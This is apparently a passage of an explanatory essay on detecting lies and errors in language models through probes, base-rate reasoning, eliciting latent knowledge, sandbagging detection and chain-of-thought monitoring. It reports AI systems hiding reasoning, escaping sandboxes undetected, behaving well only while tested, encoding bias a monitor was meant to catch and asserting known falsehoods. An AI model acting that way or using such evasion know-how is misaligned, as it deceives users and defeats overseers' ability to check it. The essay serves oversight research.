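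Reviewing and abstaining depend instead on the chance p that an answer is right. Suppose that a right answer is worth 1, a wrong answer costs c and declining to answer is worth nothing. Answering then has an expected value of

p − c(1 − p)

which is positive when p is greater than c/(1 + c). If a wrong answer costs four times as much as a right one is worth, the model should answer only when its chance of being right is above 80 per cent. Similarly, sending an answer to a reviewer who always catches errors is worthwhile when c(1 − p) is greater than the cost of the review. The model's belief does not appear in either rule. Both rules need p to be calibrated.

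For these tasks, a correctness probe also has to improve on the model's output probabilities, which take almost no extra computation to read. *Detection Without Correction* (2026) found that output confidence detected wrong answers about as well as probes, or better, in every model it tested with more than 410 million parameters. It concludes that probes are most useful when a warning is needed before the model writes anything. A medical or legal service might use the warning to block an answer before the user sees it, and a system that can look things up might use it to start a search. Sampling and comparing several answers would be too slow for this, whereas a probe needs only one quick calculation.

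A user who reads "I am 90 per cent sure" sees the model's report, not its activations. Information about reliability that stays in the activations does not help the user unless the company running the model shows a probe's estimate instead. If the 90 per cent figure reflected only how hard the question is, another model could supply it just as well, and the user would have no special reason to ask the model about itself.

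Overseers cannot choose just one of these tasks. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses "monitorability" to mean how well people can tell what an AI system is doing and whether it is working as intended. AISI's *Technical primer* (2026) lists mistakes, as well as unauthorised actions and unsanctioned strategies, among the things monitoring should detect.

### One million answers

Suppose someone uses a correctness alarm to look for lies. A model gives 1,000,000 answers, including 1,000 lies, all of them false, and 100,000 honest errors. The alarm flags 80 per cent of false answers and 5 per cent of true ones.

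| Kind of answer | Number | Flagged by the correctness alarm | Flagged by a perfect lie detector |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | 899,000 | 44,950 | 0 |
| Honest error | 100,000 | 80,000 | 0 |
| Lie | 1,000 | 800 | 1,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 125,750 | 1,000 |

The alarm is useful for choosing answers to review, because about 64 per cent of the flagged answers are false, compared with 10 per cent of all answers. But only 800 of the 125,750 flagged answers (0.6 per cent) are lies, so an investigator would have to read about 157 of them to find one lie. A better alarm would hardly help, because honest errors outnumber lies by a hundred to one. Even an alarm that flagged every false answer and no true ones would flag 101,000 answers, of which 1 per cent would be lies.

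The perfect lie detector flags every lie but none of the 100,000 honest errors, which are 99 per cent of the false answers. A reviewer who relied on it to find unreliable answers would miss almost all of them.

The example assumes that the alarm catches lies and honest errors equally often. A real correctness probe may catch fewer of the errors that resemble recall, and it may catch more of the lies if it partly tracks the model's own view of its answer. Even catching all 1,000 lies would raise their share of the alarms only to 0.8 per cent, which would make little difference to the investigator. The alarm would flag only 5 per cent of any insincere answers that were correct, the same rate as for other correct answers.

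A realistic lie detector would also perform poorly when lies are this rare. Suppose it caught 37 per cent of lies and flagged 2 per cent of honest answers, roughly what the best probe tested by Hollinsworth and colleagues achieved at a strict cut-off. In a million answers containing 1,000 lies, it would flag 370 lies and 19,980 honest answers, so fewer than 2 per cent of the flagged answers would be lies. For half of them to be lies, it could flag only about one honest answer in 2,700. AUROC doesn't show this problem because it doesn't depend on how common lies are.

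*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026) argues more generally that a high score on stored data does not justify a claim about alarms. It cites work in which a critic with an AUROC of 0.94 could make a system less successful once its warnings triggered interventions. Developers also have to decide what one alarm refers to, such as a token, a reply or a whole task. Cooney and colleagues found an error of this kind in an earlier probe, whose code calibrated a cut-off on tokens but applied it to whole replies.

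### Eliciting latent knowledge

In all these examples, someone with an answer key could identify the false answers. Supervision becomes harder when a model knows more than the people checking its work, because they can't label its answers reliably. They therefore want to use what the model knows to judge what it does. In 2021, researchers at the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, called this the problem of eliciting latent knowledge.

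The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault while its owners watch through a camera. A thief might take the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the lens. The system's internal state may encode that the diamond is gone, but the owners see nothing wrong. They want to train a "reporter", a component that reads this state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" They can train it only on cases where they know the answer.

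A reporter that states what the system knows could fit those cases, but one that predicts what a person watching the camera would conclude could fit them equally well.

| What happens | Is the diamond there? | Reporter that states what the system knows | Reporter that predicts the viewer's conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it in full view | No | No | No |
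| A thief takes it and fakes the picture | No | No | Yes |

The two reporters differ only on the third row, and the owners cannot label that row correctly because they believe the diamond is there. If they included it in the training data, they would label it "yes" and penalise the reporter they want. Jayabahu's game had the same ambiguity, since the truth and the prescribed answer always agreed on ally trials. Jayabahu could resolve it by adding labelled rival trials, but here no one has the labels.

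Methods that don't use labels avoid training the reporter on people's mistakes, but they don't remove the ambiguity. The viewer's conclusions satisfy the constraint behind contrast-consistent search just as well as the facts do, since a viewer who thinks the diamond is there also rejects the claim that it is missing. Researchers can study the problem in cases where they have an answer key. Mallen and colleagues trained models to make errors for "Bob", and Gekhman and colleagues found that a probe could correctly rank facts the model never stated. Both groups checked their probes against known answers, which the diamond's owners could not do.

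Eliciting latent knowledge differs from lie detection because the system may not have said anything false for a lie detector to find. The owners may never have asked about the diamond, or they may have trained the system to describe what the camera shows, which it does accurately.

Supervisors ultimately want the truth, but even a perfect reporter could tell them only what the model knows. If the picture had fooled the model too, nothing in the model's internal state would indicate a theft. To treat the model's knowledge as the truth, supervisors need separate evidence that it is accurate on such questions, which they can gather only where they can check its answers.

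### Two hopes for lie detectors

Cooney and colleagues describe two hopes for lie detectors. Under the weak hope, a detector is one auditing tool among several. It can be useful even if it responds to something that only correlates with lying, such as general misbehaviour, because investigators will check its warnings by other means. Under the strong hope, a detector supports confident claims about what a model believes, whether or not the model is honest, such as a claim that there is at least a 95 per cent probability that the model does not believe it has a particular goal.

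The case for the weak hope is that oversight is meant to prevent harm, whatever the model believes. A model that sincerely thinks a lethal dose of a drug is safe will pass even a perfect lie detector, and its advice is as dangerous as a lie would be. Similarly, Cooney and colleagues think it is probably possible to train an honest model that has harmful goals but isn't aware enough of them to report them. Investigators would have to look for those goals directly.

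Smith and colleagues discuss an experiment in which it is unclear whether the model's behaviour counts as deception. Researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which decided whether to approve them. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavoured countries more critically. It may have planned to conceal the reason, or it may have acquired a habit of writing harshly about those applicants without representing why. Smith and colleagues think the habit is more likely, and do not know whether a detector of strategic deception should respond to it. The harm to applicants is the same in either case, and comparing decisions across nationalities would reveal it without the need to determine what the model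 believed.

The case for the strong hope is that the most dangerous models may be those that know what they are doing. To pursue a goal across many separate conversations without anyone noticing, a model would probably have to be aware of the goal in most of them. Evidence of that awareness would also help investigators judge whether a single dangerous action was an isolated mistake. If the model believed it had a harmful goal, further attempts would be more likely.

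Smith and colleagues add that behavioural tests work best on problems the model isn't trying to hide. Developers can observe and measure flattery, for example, then adjust the training to reduce it. But a model that detected that it was being tested could behave well until the test ended, so its behaviour might look the same as an honest model's. This is a good reason to want evidence from inside the model, although it doesn't show that current probes can provide it.

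To test the weak hope, a team can build a model organism that carries out a harmful task and measure whether the detector helps catch it. Testing the strong hope also requires checking the organism's beliefs.

The strong hope also demands much higher accuracy, as another invented example shows. Investigators think there is a 20 per cent chance that a model has a hidden goal, knows about it and would deny it if asked. They ask, the model denies it, and a detector that flags 2 per cent of honest denials raises no alarm. If the detector catches a share d of lies, the probability that the model has the goal is now

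0.2(1 − d) / [0.2(1 − d) + 0.8 × 0.98]

With a detection rate d of 37 per cent, the probability falls only from 20 to about 14 per cent. Lowering it to 5 per cent would require a detection rate of about 79 per cent. Asking again would help only if the detector's errors varied from one question to the next.

The calculation also assumes that a detection rate measured on model organisms holds for the model under investigation. Cooney and colleagues give two reasons it might not. A capable model might recognise that researchers were testing a lie detector and make its lies easy to detect during the test. Researchers who build model organisms also have far less computing power and data than the companies that train leading models, so the organisms' lies may be easier to detect than lies that full-scale training could produce. Cooney and colleagues propose contests in which one team trains models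 to evade the detector and another tries to catch them, but they did not train their own organisms this way.

Cooney and colleagues think the strong hope is well out of reach but the weak hope is plausible. Even on prompted lies, the best single-layer probe they found for one large open model had a balanced accuracy of 0.91, which they consider too low for confident claims about beliefs. They also question whether improving lie detectors specifically is the best use of effort, since harder model organisms would help test many other auditing methods too.

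### What developers and evaluators measure

Developers and evaluators have mostly reported uses of activations that are closer to the weak hope. Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos Preview, a report on the model's abilities and risks, covers large-scale monitoring of activations during reinforcement learning. According to *Section 4b*, an online summary of part of the card, an automated system picked out features for concepts such as reward hacking, deception, distress and evaluation awareness (recognising that a situation is a test). It regularly sampled training transcripts, flagged those in which a feature's activation reached the 99th percentile, grouped them and filtered them for concerning behaviour.

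The features came from a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many separate patterns. Researchers fit it without labels and then decide which patterns correspond to which concepts. A "deception" feature of this kind measures how strongly the concept is present, not whether the model is lying. It could be active because the model is deceiving someone or reading a story about fraud. A cut-off at the 99th percentile also selects the highest-scoring transcripts even if none of them contains deception. The feature therefore reduces the number of transcripts to examine, and the later filtering has to establish what happened in them.

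Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two configurations of the same model, reports separate behavioural tests of honesty, using the benchmark of Ren and colleagues, and of factual accuracy. Under pressure, the model was less honest than recent Claude models. It more often followed instructions to assert claims it knew to be false when it judged them fairly harmless. On factual questions answered from memory, it abstained less often than Claude Mythos 5 and gave both more right answers and more wrong ones. A single measure of false statements would have mixed these two findings. The card's analysis of the model's internals is separate from both tests and serves as a check on how reliable the alignment assessment is.

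Other probes measure whether a conversation is harmful, in order to detect misuse by the user. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) describes proposals for misuse classifiers that reuse activations the model has already computed, which takes less compute than having a second language model process the full text. Lie detectors and correctness alarms can't replace these probes, because accurate instructions for making a weapon would pass both.

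Evaluators have also tried to detect when a model knows that it is being tested or is sandbagging, which means deliberately performing below its ability. In December 2025, AISI published the results of an auditing game that compared ten ways of detecting sandbagging. A correctness probe alone could not distinguish sandbagging from inability, because both produce wrong answers.

*Probing Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) trained linear probes to distinguish tests from real use and applied them to four safety evaluations about deception. It checked the probes on new data, using benchmark questions as examples of tests and real users' requests as examples of deployment. These labels record where a prompt came from rather than whether the model took it for a test. A probe could therefore succeed by detecting the style of benchmark questions, much as a truth probe can succeed by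 detecting probable text.

### As written reasoning becomes less informative

Many developers still depend on reading what models write while they reason. OpenAI reports monitoring this reasoning to detect reward hacking and other misbehaviour, both in its leading reasoning models and in agents it uses internally. In May 2026, Jordan Taylor, who works on oversight at AISI, gave a fairly positive personal assessment that when AI systems deliberately misbehaved, people could usually catch them, for example by reading their reasoning or because the systems admitted it.

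By December, the outlook was worse. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties that make models possible to monitor were weakening, some faster than the team had expected. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) explains that monitoring usually means having one AI agent review another's actions and reasoning text. This is less useful if the important reasoning never appears in the text.

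A Chinese news report, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), gives some of AISI's figures. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, without writing out any working, solved mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student an estimated 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could solve only problems that would take such a student up to about 6 minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, but still struggled to do this over tens of thousands of words. AISI tested this only with explicit instructions, so the result does not show how often models leave content out in ordinary use.

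In another test, AISI told models to escape from simulated sandboxes, environments that restrict what a program can do. The monitor had access to their actions but not their reasoning. In the weakest sandbox, Claude Mythos 5.2 escaped undetected in 45 per cent of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15 per cent for earlier models. It refused to try in 64 per cent of runs, so undetected escapes made up about 16 per cent of all runs. AISI used a pre-release version of the model with its safeguards turned off. The monitor still detected nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

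OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) offers an explanation for the trend. Models that predicted text better after their initial training also reasoned better without writing their reasoning down. Reinforcement learning and training on text produced by other models could make a model better at controlling what it writes. OpenAI regards both abilities as imperfect signs of how hard a model is to monitor, but concludes that more intelligent models will be harder to monitor through their reasoning. It notes that a monitor can also examine actions and activations.

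This makes activation probes more valuable but harder to test, because the main tests on model organisms relied on written reasoning to label lies. If models stop writing down what they believe, researchers will need other evidence to label lies, such as the translation task that Cooney and colleagues used.
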